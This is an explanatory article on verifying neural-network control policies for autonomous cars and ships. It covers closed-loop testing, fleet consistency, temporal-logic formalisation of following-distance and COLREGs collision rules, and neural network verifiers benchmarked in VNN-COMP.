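# Verifying learned control policies in autonomous cars and ships, and keeping their behaviour consistent across a fleet

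## What a learned control policy is and what verifying it involves

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a vehicle observes to a manoeuvre or a control command. Engineers train it on recorded driving or by trial and error in simulation, rather than writing it out as rules. The result is a very long list of numbers that nobody can read as they would a program. Verifying the policy means finding out whether a vehicle it controls behaves as specified.

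The software in an autonomous car waiting to pull out of a side road has to output either "go" or "wait" several times a second as another car approaches along the main road. A ship has to make a similar but slower choice between holding course and turning when another vessel crosses ahead. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) require the power-driven ship that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way, but they leave the timing and size of the turn to the person or software steering.

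In both cars and ships, the policy sits somewhere between the sensors and the actuators (the steering, brakes, engine or rudder). Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a modular layout in which a sensor captures images, a perception network estimates from them where the vehicle is, a controller turns the estimate into commands, and the vehicle's dynamics turn the commands into motion. In their examples, the learned part is the perception network. A learned policy can also come later in the sequence, where it uses a list of nearby objects, with their positions and speeds, to choose a manoeuvre that conventional code then carries out. In a system trained end to end, a single network turns camera images into a path or a steering command.

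In a modular car, an engineer can compare the estimated distance to an approaching vehicle with the true distance and work out how much error the rest of the system can tolerate. A network trained end to end may not compute that distance as a separate quantity, so the requirement has to apply to the car's behaviour.

### The closed loop

Two equations describe the vehicle and its policy together:

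x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

u(t) = π(o(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, which consists of the position, speed and heading of the vehicle and of everything moving near it. The command is u(t). The disturbance w(t) is anything the policy does not control, such as a gust, a current, a wet patch of road or another driver speeding up. The dynamics, f, give the state one step later. The observation o(t) is the sensor data, which the policy π maps to the command. The observation depends on the state but differs from it, because a parked lorry can hide a cyclist and spray can obscure a camera's view.

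The system is a closed loop because each command changes the state, which changes the next observation. An open-loop test leaves out this feedback. The tester plays a recording to the policy and compares the policy's commands with the recorded driver's.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference can matter. An autonomous car is about to cross the path of another car, which is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. Crossing takes 3 seconds, and the policy outputs "go". One second later the other car is 45 metres away, but the perception network estimates 35, and the policy brakes. Half a second after that, the autonomous car has slowed too much to clear the lane in time, so the policy keeps braking. Two seconds after setting off, the autonomous car is stopped across the lane with the other car 30 metres away. If the other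 driver reacts only then, their car travels 15 metres during a one-second reaction time and would need another 19 to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared, so the two cars collide. Had the autonomous car kept going, it would have cleared the lane with a second to spare.

The same policy can also be tested on a recording of a human driver who made this turn without hesitating, with one command every half second. The policy commands braking once, at the moment of the bad estimate. The next recorded observation comes from a car that kept going, so the policy outputs "go" again. Five of its six commands match the driver's, so it scores 83 per cent, even though it causes a crash when its own commands move the car.

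In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran and Xiang (2020) make the same distinction between research that checks the network alone and research that checks it in a closed loop with the physics of the vehicle. A requirement for the network alone usually concerns its outputs, such as "never output 'go' from standstill when the estimated gap is under 3.5 seconds". A requirement for the closed loop usually concerns the states of the vehicle, such as "never come within a metre of another vehicle". The policy in the example obeyed the rule about its outputs at every step but still broke the rule about the vehicle.

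### Verification and validation, proof and tests

A specification is a precise statement of required or forbidden behaviour. Verification means checking whether the system meets the specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is right for the conditions the vehicle will face. The 3.5-second rule fails validation because it covers a car about to set off but not one that has already entered the lane, where stopping may be the worst option.

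Such omissions are easy to make. Mitra and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that taxis by camera and must never leave the taxiway. They write this requirement as |cte| ≤ d, where cte is the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centre line) and d is a limit set by the width of the pavement. An aircraft could satisfy the requirement and still run into a fuel truck parked on the line. A proof can't reveal this gap, because it only shows that the system meets the specification as written. Finding the gap requires accident records, trials in real conditions and people who know the traffic. The operational design domain (the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the vehicle is meant to operate) can also leave out conditions that matter. A guarantee that holds only in daylight on dry roads is of little use for a taxi that works at night in the rain.

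Evidence that a policy meets its specification comes as proof or as test results. A proof covers every case that a mathematical model allows, including cases nobody thought to test, but it may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate. Test results cover only the cases that someone ran, but they can come from the full software or the actual vehicle. Mitra and colleagues similarly say that simulation and field testing work on full-scale systems but give no guarantees, while formal verification gives guarantees but is hard to scale. Perception networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic state-of-the-art networks, and the camera and its surroundings are also hard to model. Tran and Xiang add that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable in the worst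 case as the network grows.

Some methods fall in between. The taxiing requirement can also be expressed as the probability that the aircraft ever strays further than d from the centre line. A computer can calculate this probability exactly from a model in which the perception network makes errors at certain rates. But those rates come from a set of test images, so the result is only as accurate as the images are representative of the airport. To assess a developer's claim to have verified a policy, one needs to know which specification and which model of the world the developer used.

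### What "adaptive" can mean

People call learned policies "adaptive" in three different senses, and the safety argument depends on which one applies. A developer may train a policy offline and then fix it, so its parameters don't change during service. A developer may instead keep retraining the policy and send each new version to the whole fleet. Each version is fixed while in use, but every update is a new policy that someone has to check. Finally, the policy may keep learning on the vehicle itself. The vehicle then soon runs a different policy from the one that passed the tests, and policies diverge across the fleet because each vehicle learns from different experiences.

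Operators' disclosures suggest that they train policies away from the road and then distribute them to the fleet. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the Chinese robotaxi developer's third-quarter results, describes a driving policy that learns basic skills in pre-training and then improves by reinforcement learning, in which it drives repeatedly through varied simulated traffic and the training adjusts it according to the outcomes. The company argues to investors that only this second stage can take a policy beyond the limits of human driving data, but this claim about the method does not show how safe the product is.

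After some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into floodwater, all 3,791 vehicles in the resulting recall received an interim software update, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The case shows that an update can be distributed to thousands of cars, but it is unclear whether Waymo retrained any network for it. Neither company describes cars that learn while carrying passengers, though this is only weak evidence that no fleet does so.

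### Consistency across a fleet

Fleet consistency is the degree to which vehicles meant to behave alike do so in the same situation. The term covers comparisons between vehicles, between software versions and between places, and the loop equations help distinguish them.

Vehicles in a fleet run the same policy π, but their dynamics f and sensors differ. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 the Texas register of automated vehicles held 773 Tesla Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without steering wheel or pedals, and 734 Tesla Model Ys, along with 874 Jaguar I-Paces and 447 Ojai vehicles from Waymo. Tesla plans to run the same software in both of its models. If the two models differ in weight, braking or camera position, the same command produces different motion and the same street produces different images. Two cars of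 the same model can also differ because of worn tyres or a camera knocked out of line, and a laden ship turns differently from a sister ship in ballast.

A software update replaces the old policy π with a new one and leaves the vehicle unchanged. The main concern is whether the new version still handles everything the old one did. A regression is a situation that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.

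Even when the policy and vehicle stay the same, surroundings differ from place to place, including other drivers' habits, road markings, weather and the density of small boats. Identical behaviour is not always the aim, because traffic laws vary and a harbour may have its own rules. Someone therefore has to specify which differences are legitimate before the others can be counted as faults. A comparison of how Tesla's cars behave in Austin and Dallas would be evidence that the software transfers to new environments. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) treats the opening of the second city as validation of this, but the opening shows only that Tesla was confident enough to operate there.

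Reading the code does not show how a learned policy will behave, because the program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and the network's parameters determine its behaviour. Vehicles with identical code can drive differently if their parameters differ, and even vehicles with identical code and parameters can drive differently if one has its camera mounted higher. Reading the parameters does not help either. Tran and Xiang describe neural networks as often incomprehensible to humans and point out that even slight changes to an input can produce unexpected and wrong outputs.

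Average scores also fail because they combine results that need to be separated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version handles 990 of 1,000 test situations and the new one also handles 990. If the two versions fail in different situations, the update has introduced ten regressions without changing the score. Collision rates from public roads have the same limitation. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which draws on data from the state's regulator, says Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. That is good news about the fleet as a whole, but the rate counts any contact, however minor, and pools every car, software version and county. If one type of car drove two-thirds of the miles with 3 collisions per million and another drove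 the rest with 12 (again invented figures), the average would still be 6.0.

A consistent fleet can still be unsafe. If every vehicle runs the same faulty policy, one kind of situation can cause them all to fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its consequences grow with the number of vehicles.

### The size of today's fleets

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives 4,000 to 4,500, in 15 American metropolitan areas. Stumpf also reports, from unnamed sources, plans for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Reaching 8,000 would have required the fleet to double in about ten weeks, so these plans are best read as ambitions. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September and drove 33.3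 million miles in the third quarter, according to Hubbard. At that mileage, a fault that occurs once in a million miles would occur about 33 times in a quarter.

Tesla's fleet is smaller and has grown faster. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counted 1,556 Tesla vehicles on the Texas register on 25 November 2026, up from 739 on 9 October, though a registered car may not carry riders. In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. The available figures for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, are for distance. It drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and had driven more than 390 million in total by 31 October, as 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported from Baidu's results.

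Companies' mileage totals are hard to compare. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by early December and Tesla more than 10 million, but notes that Tesla had not made clear whether its total included supervised miles.

The numbers are far smaller at sea. *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), an announcement by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, presents a non-mandatory safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). It gives no comparable count, but describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as "currently limited", with more on trial. This category is broader than ships with learned policies, because a person on shore may be steering a crewless ship. Robotaxi operators can already look for rare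 failures in tens of millions of miles of service, but most of the evidence about a learned policy on a ship has to come from analysis, simulation and trials with a few vessels.

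## Turning traffic rules into properties that can be checked

Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance and ships' officers to act in ample time. People can follow such rules without agreeing on a number, but a program that checks a learned policy needs the distance in metres and the time in minutes. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to choose quantities the program can measure and state what values they may take and when.

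### A minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, includes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. The gap is calculated for a worst case in which the front car, travelling at v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car, travelling at v_r when the front car starts to brake, may accelerate at a during its response time ρ. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking that it can be relied on to achieve in an emergency.

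- During the response time, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a.
- Braking to a stop from that speed takes another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min).
- The front car travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops.

The cars stay apart if the rear car's total distance is no greater than the front car's distance plus the gap. The minimum gap is therefore

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

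or zero if this comes out negative, as it can when the front car is much faster. The formula only compares the places where the two cars stop. That is enough as long as b_min is no greater than b_max, but a rear car that brakes harder than the front one could hit it while both are still moving.

Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. All of these values are illustrative. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 40.4 metres. At that speed the rear car is about two seconds behind. Other assumptions about braking give very different answers:

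| b_min, rear car (m/s²) | b_max, front car (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 45.4 |

Doubling b_min from 4 to 8 cuts the gap by two-thirds, so a developer could make a policy that follows too closely pass the check by claiming better brakes. If the car keeps the 40.4 metres but can only brake at 3 because the road is wet, it meets the specification at every moment, yet in the worst case it hits the stationary car ahead at 10.5 metres per second, about 38 km/h. The braking values also matter for consistency across a fleet, because a loaded van needs a longer gap than an empty saloon. If each vehicle uses its own b_min, vehicles following the same rule will keep different distances.

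### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for stating when a condition on changing quantities has to hold. The simplest formulas are comparisons, such as g − d > 0, where g is the actual gap and d the minimum. Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with three operators that refer to time: G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). A subscript gives the interval in seconds. The following rule for a 30-second run is

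G[0,30] (g − d > 0)

which means that the gap exceeds the minimum throughout the run.

A run can satisfy this formula comfortably or barely. Its robustness is a number that expresses the margin, positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, where they train a ship policy on its own rule violations, give the usual definition:

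- The robustness of a comparison h > 0 is the value of h.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in the interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- For "A until B", one takes each moment at which B might come true and finds the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value beforehand. The robustness is the highest of these results.

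Suppose the gap exceeds the minimum by 6 metres at the start of a run, by 1.5 at its narrowest and by 4 at the end. The robustness is the smallest of these margins, 1.5 metres. If the gap had dipped to 2 metres below the minimum for half a second, the robustness would have been −2 metres, even without a collision. A tester can use these scores to rank runs, then search for worse runs similar to the lowest-scoring ones.

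The formula above is still too strict for real traffic, because another driver can cut in and reduce the gap below the minimum through no fault of the car behind. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety therefore also specifies how the rear car must respond. Once the gap is too short, the car must start braking at b_min or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is long enough again. In temporal logic, this rule is an "implies" with an "until" inside it.

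A run in which A never happens automatically, or "vacuously", satisfies a formula of the type "A implies B". For example, a ship that never meets another ship obeys every collision rule. In one test by Müller and colleagues, an ordinary learned policy complied with the rules in 95.7 per cent of 10,000 random scenarios, but the rules applied in only 21 per cent of them, and in those scenarios the policy complied 78.3 per cent of the time. A developer who reports a compliance rate should therefore also report how often the rule applied.

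### The collision rules at sea

Rule 8 of the COLREGs, as reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires any action to avoid a collision to be positive, "made in ample time" and taken with due regard to good seamanship. A change of course or speed must be large enough for another vessel to notice by eye or on radar, and the rule advises against a series of small changes. The ships must pass at a safe distance.

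Rules 13 to 15 describe three encounters between power-driven ships at risk of collision. A ship that comes up on another from behind is overtaking and must keep clear (Rule 13). Two ships that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses must both turn to starboard, so that each passes on the other's port side (Rule 14). When two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep clear and should avoid crossing ahead (Rule 15).

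The ship that has to keep clear is the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action. The other ship is the stand-on vessel, and Rule 17 requires it to hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. The stand-on vessel may act once it is apparent that the give-way vessel is not keeping clear, and it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

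Navigators judge the risk of collision from the closest point of approach, the moment at which two ships will be nearest if neither changes course or speed. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, use the two standard measures, which are the time to that moment (TCPA) and the distance between the ships when it comes (DCPA). If p is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v its relative velocity, then

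TCPA = −(p·v)/|v|²

DCPA = |p + v·TCPA|

where p·v is the dot product. A short time and a small distance together mean danger.

Krasowski and Althoff, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021), turned the rules for two power-driven ships into formulas. They used metric temporal logic, which has the same time operators but gives a true or false answer. They describe theirs as the first formalisation of the COLREGs in temporal logic, though researchers at the University of Bremen had already built a language for the rules on a spatio-temporal logic in *Towards Safe Navigation by Formalizing Navigation Rules*. Each encounter becomes a geometric condition:

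| Encounter | Position of the other ship | Heading of the other ship | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Within 5° of straight ahead | Within 5° of the opposite course | Turn to starboard by at least 20° |
| Crossing, own ship gives way | Between 5° and 112.5° to starboard | Towards own ship's port side | Turn to starboard by at least 20° |
| Overtaking | Own ship is in the 135° sector behind it, and faster | Within 67.5° of own course | Turn either way by at least 20° |

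In every row, the two ships must also be on course to collide within 420 seconds if neither changes course or speed. The program works this out from a velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would bring one's own ship into contact with the other. With the parameters that Krasowski and Althoff chose, the crossing rule is

G ( crossing begins and lasts 60 s ⇒ F[0,120] (turned at least 20° to starboard) and F[60,180] (no longer crossing) )

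The ship has the first 60 seconds to establish that the encounter is real. It must complete the turn within 120 seconds of the start, and the turn must have removed the risk by 180 seconds.

### A crossing encounter in numbers

An autonomous ship is heading north at 8 metres per second, about 15.5 knots. Another ship is 3,500 metres to the east and 3,220 metres to the north, heading west at the same speed. The positions, speeds and safe distance in this example are invented, but the 420-second threshold, the 20-degree turn and the time limits come from the published formula.

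The relative position is (3,500, 3,220) and the relative velocity is (−8, −8). The ships reach their closest point of approach after 53,760/128 = 420 seconds, when the relative position is (140, −140) and they are 198 metres apart. This is less than the safe passing distance of 800 metres used in this example, so there is a risk of collision. The other ship is about 47 degrees to starboard and heading to port, which makes the autonomous ship the give-way vessel. The ships are now 4,756 metres apart, close to the 2.5 nautical miles at which Krasowski and Althoff calculate that a ship would have to act if both were doing 15 knots.

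The autonomous ship waits 60 seconds and then turns. The table shows the margins for four turns, each treated as instantaneous. Degrees and metres can't be compared directly, so Müller and colleagues convert each margin to seconds by dividing it by the fastest rate at which the ship could change it. Here the turning margin is divided by an assumed maximum turning rate of 1 degree per second, and the distance margin by an assumed top speed of 10 metres per second. The formula joins the two requirements with "and", so the robustness is the smaller margin in seconds.

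| Turn to starboard | Closest approach (m) | Turning margin (s) | Distance margin (s) | Robustness (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | −20 | −60 | −60 |
| 5° | 20 | −15 | −78 | −78 |
| 25° | 688 | +5 | −11 | −11 |
| 40° | 1,207 | +20 | +41 | +20 |

The 5-degree turn is worse than doing nothing. On its original course, the ship would pass just ahead of the other, but the small turn delays it just enough for the two to meet. The larger turns take it behind the other ship. The 25-degree turn is large enough to count as a manoeuvre but still brings the ships too close, so only the 40-degree turn satisfies both parts of the formula.

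Krasowski and Althoff also ran their formulas on recorded tracks of 1,298 vessels off the coasts of the United States in January 2019. On average, 98 per cent of the vessels obeyed all the rules. This suggests that the formulas don't classify ordinary navigation as a violation. It is weaker evidence that the thresholds are right, because ships on the open sea can easily stay so far apart that the rules never apply, and they then count as compliant.

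A formula can also contain an ordinary mistake. According to the text of the 2021 paper, a collision counts as possible when the time to collision is shorter than the threshold, but the printed inequality is reversed. Taken literally, it would flag ships more than seven minutes away and ignore closer ones. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's example fits the text and Müller and colleagues give the inequality correctly. Anyone adopting a formal rule should still test it on a few encounters where an experienced navigator knows the answer.

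### Vague words, exceptions and conflicting duties

*Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) lists terms in the COLREGs that have no measurable definition, including "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance". The five researchers all work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. They wrote signal temporal logic (STL) formulas for Rules 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17 to test collision avoidance systems in simulation.

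"Early" has to be defined as a time or a distance, and neither works everywhere. At a closing speed of 11 metres per second, seven minutes corresponds to more than 4.6 kilometres. If one ship is overtaking another at 1 metre per second, it corresponds to 420 metres, which may be little more than the length of a large ship. Pedersen and colleagues therefore added minimum distances based on the length of the other ship. For Rule 17, they suggest that a stand-on vessel should hold its course until the other ship is within seven minutes, may manoeuvre after that, and must manoeuvre once the other ship is within five. The other ship should never come within two minutes. They present these limits as examples that would vary with the vessel and the place.

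Krasowski and Althoff's formulas define a "substantial" turn as 20 degrees, though a crew might not notice such a turn in poor visibility. The COLREGs also give no angle for the boundary between a head-on and a crossing encounter, and the literature usually uses 5 or 10 degrees. A ship that sees another 7 degrees off its port bow, on a nearly opposite course, would have to turn under the 10-degree setting but hold its course under the 5-degree one. Two fleets with different settings could therefore classify the same encounter differently while both pass their own checks.

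Rule 7 requires a ship in any doubt to assume that a risk of collision exists, but a formula applied to exact positions cannot represent doubt. The usual remedy is to add a margin for error. Patil and colleagues, for example, enlarge the velocity obstacle by the greatest error they expect in the other ship's estimated position and velocity.

Good seamanship is harder to express. Rule 2 holds a ship responsible for neglecting any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires, and no list of such precautions could be complete. Pedersen and colleagues represent Rule 2 by requiring that the safety regions around two ships never overlap, which captures its purpose in only one kind of situation. Rule 6, on safe speed, lists twelve factors, including background light at night and the limitations of the radar. The 2021 formula requires only a speed between zero and 20 metres per second.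 Pedersen and colleagues improve on this by lowering the limit for poor visibility, dense traffic and nearness to the shore, but someone still has to choose how much weight to give each factor.

Lawful exceptions need their own formulas. Rule 2 of the COLREGs allows a ship to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, just as a car may have to cross a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, added an emergency rule that takes priority over the others. It applies when the other ship could reach the controlled ship's path within a set time, whatever the other ship does. They could define when the emergency starts and ends, but not what a correct manoeuvre is, because the COLREGs don't explain how to minimise the risk. They designed a reasonable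 manoeuvre instead, and acknowledged that they could not verify it against the law.

Putting rules in order of priority can also introduce errors. In the 2024 version, the duty to stand on has the lowest priority, so a ship stops standing on if the geometry changes and it becomes the give-way vessel. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach Rule 13(d). Suppose a faster ship approaches from behind and draws level on the starboard side. It is now where a crossing ship would be, and a program that uses only current positions could make the slower ship give way. Rule 13(d) requires the overtaking ship to keep clear until it is finally past, however the bearing changes, so a correct formula has to account for how the encounter began.

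The most serious gap is in encounters between three or more ships. A ship being overtaken has to hold its course, but it also has to give way if a third ship is crossing from starboard, and no manoeuvre satisfies both rules. Krasowski and Althoff limited their 2024 work to two ships because the COLREGs don't say how to resolve such conflicts. They had argued earlier that regulators would have to address the problem before autonomous ships could enter commercial service. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of monitoring the same rules during a voyage, still specifies each encounter for two vessels.

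Robustness scores at least make it possible to compare imperfect options. Pedersen and colleagues simulated a ship that met one vessel head-on while a second crossed from its port side. The ship had to turn to starboard for the first vessel and hold its course for the second, and neither vessel gave way. A simple turn to starboard scored well against the first vessel, but against the second it scored −0.13 on Rule 8 and −1.0, the lowest possible value, on Rule 17. When the ship turned a full circle before turning to starboard, every score was positive, although the Rule 8 score against the second vessel was only 0.01.

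The same manoeuvre, a full circle, scored a perfect 1.0 on Rule 17, which requires a stand-on vessel to hold its course. Few navigators would say that a circling ship is holding its course. The score may be perfect because a full circle produces no net change of course, though the paper does not discuss this. The circle may well have been the safest choice, but the score alone does not establish that it was good seamanship.

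### Should a formula fix one reading of the law?

Software that controls a car or ship already contains an interpretation of the traffic rules. Krasowski and Althoff point out that ship planners often build the COLREGs in through distance thresholds, imaginary obstacles or penalties, which makes it hard to see how their developers understood the rules. A learned policy is even harder to inspect, because its interpretation of "ample time" is spread across its parameters. Writing a rule as a formula makes the interpretation explicit, so a regulator, a captain or a rival developer can dispute it. The same formula can be applied to any policy, so an assessor can test two systems, or two versions of one system, against the same standard.

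The objection to fixed thresholds is that the COLREGs are deliberately open. They rely on judgement because no one can foresee every combination of weather, traffic and sea room, and a threshold replaces that judgement with a number that is wrong in some situations. Krasowski and Althoff concede that acting at 2.5 nautical miles may be too cautious near the shore. Training makes the problem worse, because a policy rewarded for a 20-degree turn gets no extra reward for turning further, even where a careful officer would turn 60 degrees. On roads, the British standard of a "careful and competent" driver is just as hard to reduce to a list of limits.

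Defenders of formal rules reply that the numbers can be adjusted. A developer can set different values for a harbour and for the open sea, and Pedersen and colleagues plan to refine theirs by studying recorded traffic and accidents and by interviewing experienced navigators. This answers complaints about any particular threshold well, and leaving the interpretation hidden in the software is plainly worse. Adjusting the numbers helps less with duties such as good seamanship, where it is hard to know what to measure. It is therefore sensible to treat a violation as something the developer must explain and compliance as one part of the evidence, and to have experienced drivers or navigators review the runs that satisfy the formulas.

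## Proving properties of the network and of the vehicle it steers

A neural network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It tries to prove that every input in the range gives an output with that property, or to find a counterexample, an input whose output lacks it. For the car waiting at a side road, the range could contain every combination of the approaching car's speed and distance that leaves too little time to cross, and the property would be that the network outputs "wait". A tester can't try all of the infinitely many inputs in this range, but a verifier can still cover them because the network consists of simple pieces.

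In many of the networks in this section, each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

### Exact search

For any fixed combination of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check the property for that case. Checking every combination would determine whether the property holds, but 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, so an exact solver has to rule out most of them in groups.

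A satisfiability solver can prove properties of a network by combining logic with arithmetic. It assumes, say, that the first ReLU is active and the fifth inactive, and checks whether any input in the range is consistent with both assumptions. If none is, the solver records the conflict and skips every case that contains both assumptions.

A mixed-integer solver describes each ReLU with inequalities and a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then its output y satisfies

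y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

These constraints force y to equal z when δ = 1 and to equal zero when δ = 0. The solver searches for input and switch values that violate the property, using methods engineers first developed for problems such as scheduling.

Both kinds of solver are complete, meaning they always reach an answer given enough time. In principle they are also sound, meaning they never verify a property that is false of the model analysed. But in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

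### Bounds and branching

A faster approach is to calculate limits on the output without examining cases. Take the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

for x between 0 and 1. Both ReLUs are active throughout this range, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, replaces each quantity by its lowest and highest values. The first ReLU lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [0, 2]. These bounds are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not record that both terms contain the same x. The difference could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

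Linear bounds keep that information because they express each neuron as a function of x for as long as possible. Here, the first ReLU is exactly x + 1 and the second is exactly x, so subtracting the second from the first cancels x and gives 1.

If a ReLU can be either active or inactive, no single line describes it. The verifier then uses one line above it and one below:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

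where α may be any number from 0 to 1. Let x range from −2 to 2 in the same network. Its output now lies between 0 and 1, while interval arithmetic gives [−2, 3]. The upper line for the first ReLU is 3(x + 2)/4 and the lower line for the second is αx. With α = 3/4, the difference is 1.5 for every x, so f(x) ≤ 1.5. The corresponding lower bound is −0.5. These limits are much tighter, but they wouldn't prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.2.

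Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part again. For x from 0 to 2, both ReLUs are active and f(x) = 1. For x from −2 to 0, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most (x + 2)/2, which never exceeds 1. Both parts satisfy the property, so it holds for the whole range. In a larger network, the verifier drops each part once it is proved and keeps splitting the rest. In the worst case, the number of cases is again exponential.

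The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, works in this way. It adjusts the slopes α to get the tightest bounds, and its β step includes each split's constraints in the calculation. It runs on graphics processors, which can work through many parts at once. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, presents an addition that cuts down the parts that still need checking.

### ACAS Xu and the network verification competition

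The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to carry on. Its original logic was a lookup table of about two gigabytes, too large for much aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory.

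In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published *Reluplex*, an exact solver that they applied to these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It first allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input implies, then corrects these mismatches one by one, splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when corrections keep failing. One of the ten properties requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

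The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition still includes these properties, as 186 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that each tool had 116 seconds per problem. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now presents the same task as a worked exercise for users of commercial engineering software.

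Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. For each problem, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the points so that all 16 benchmarks in the main track counted equally.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict check | The same, with a tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
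| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN also won the four previous competitions. VNN-COMP scheduled the next one for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon, so the ranking may have changed since.

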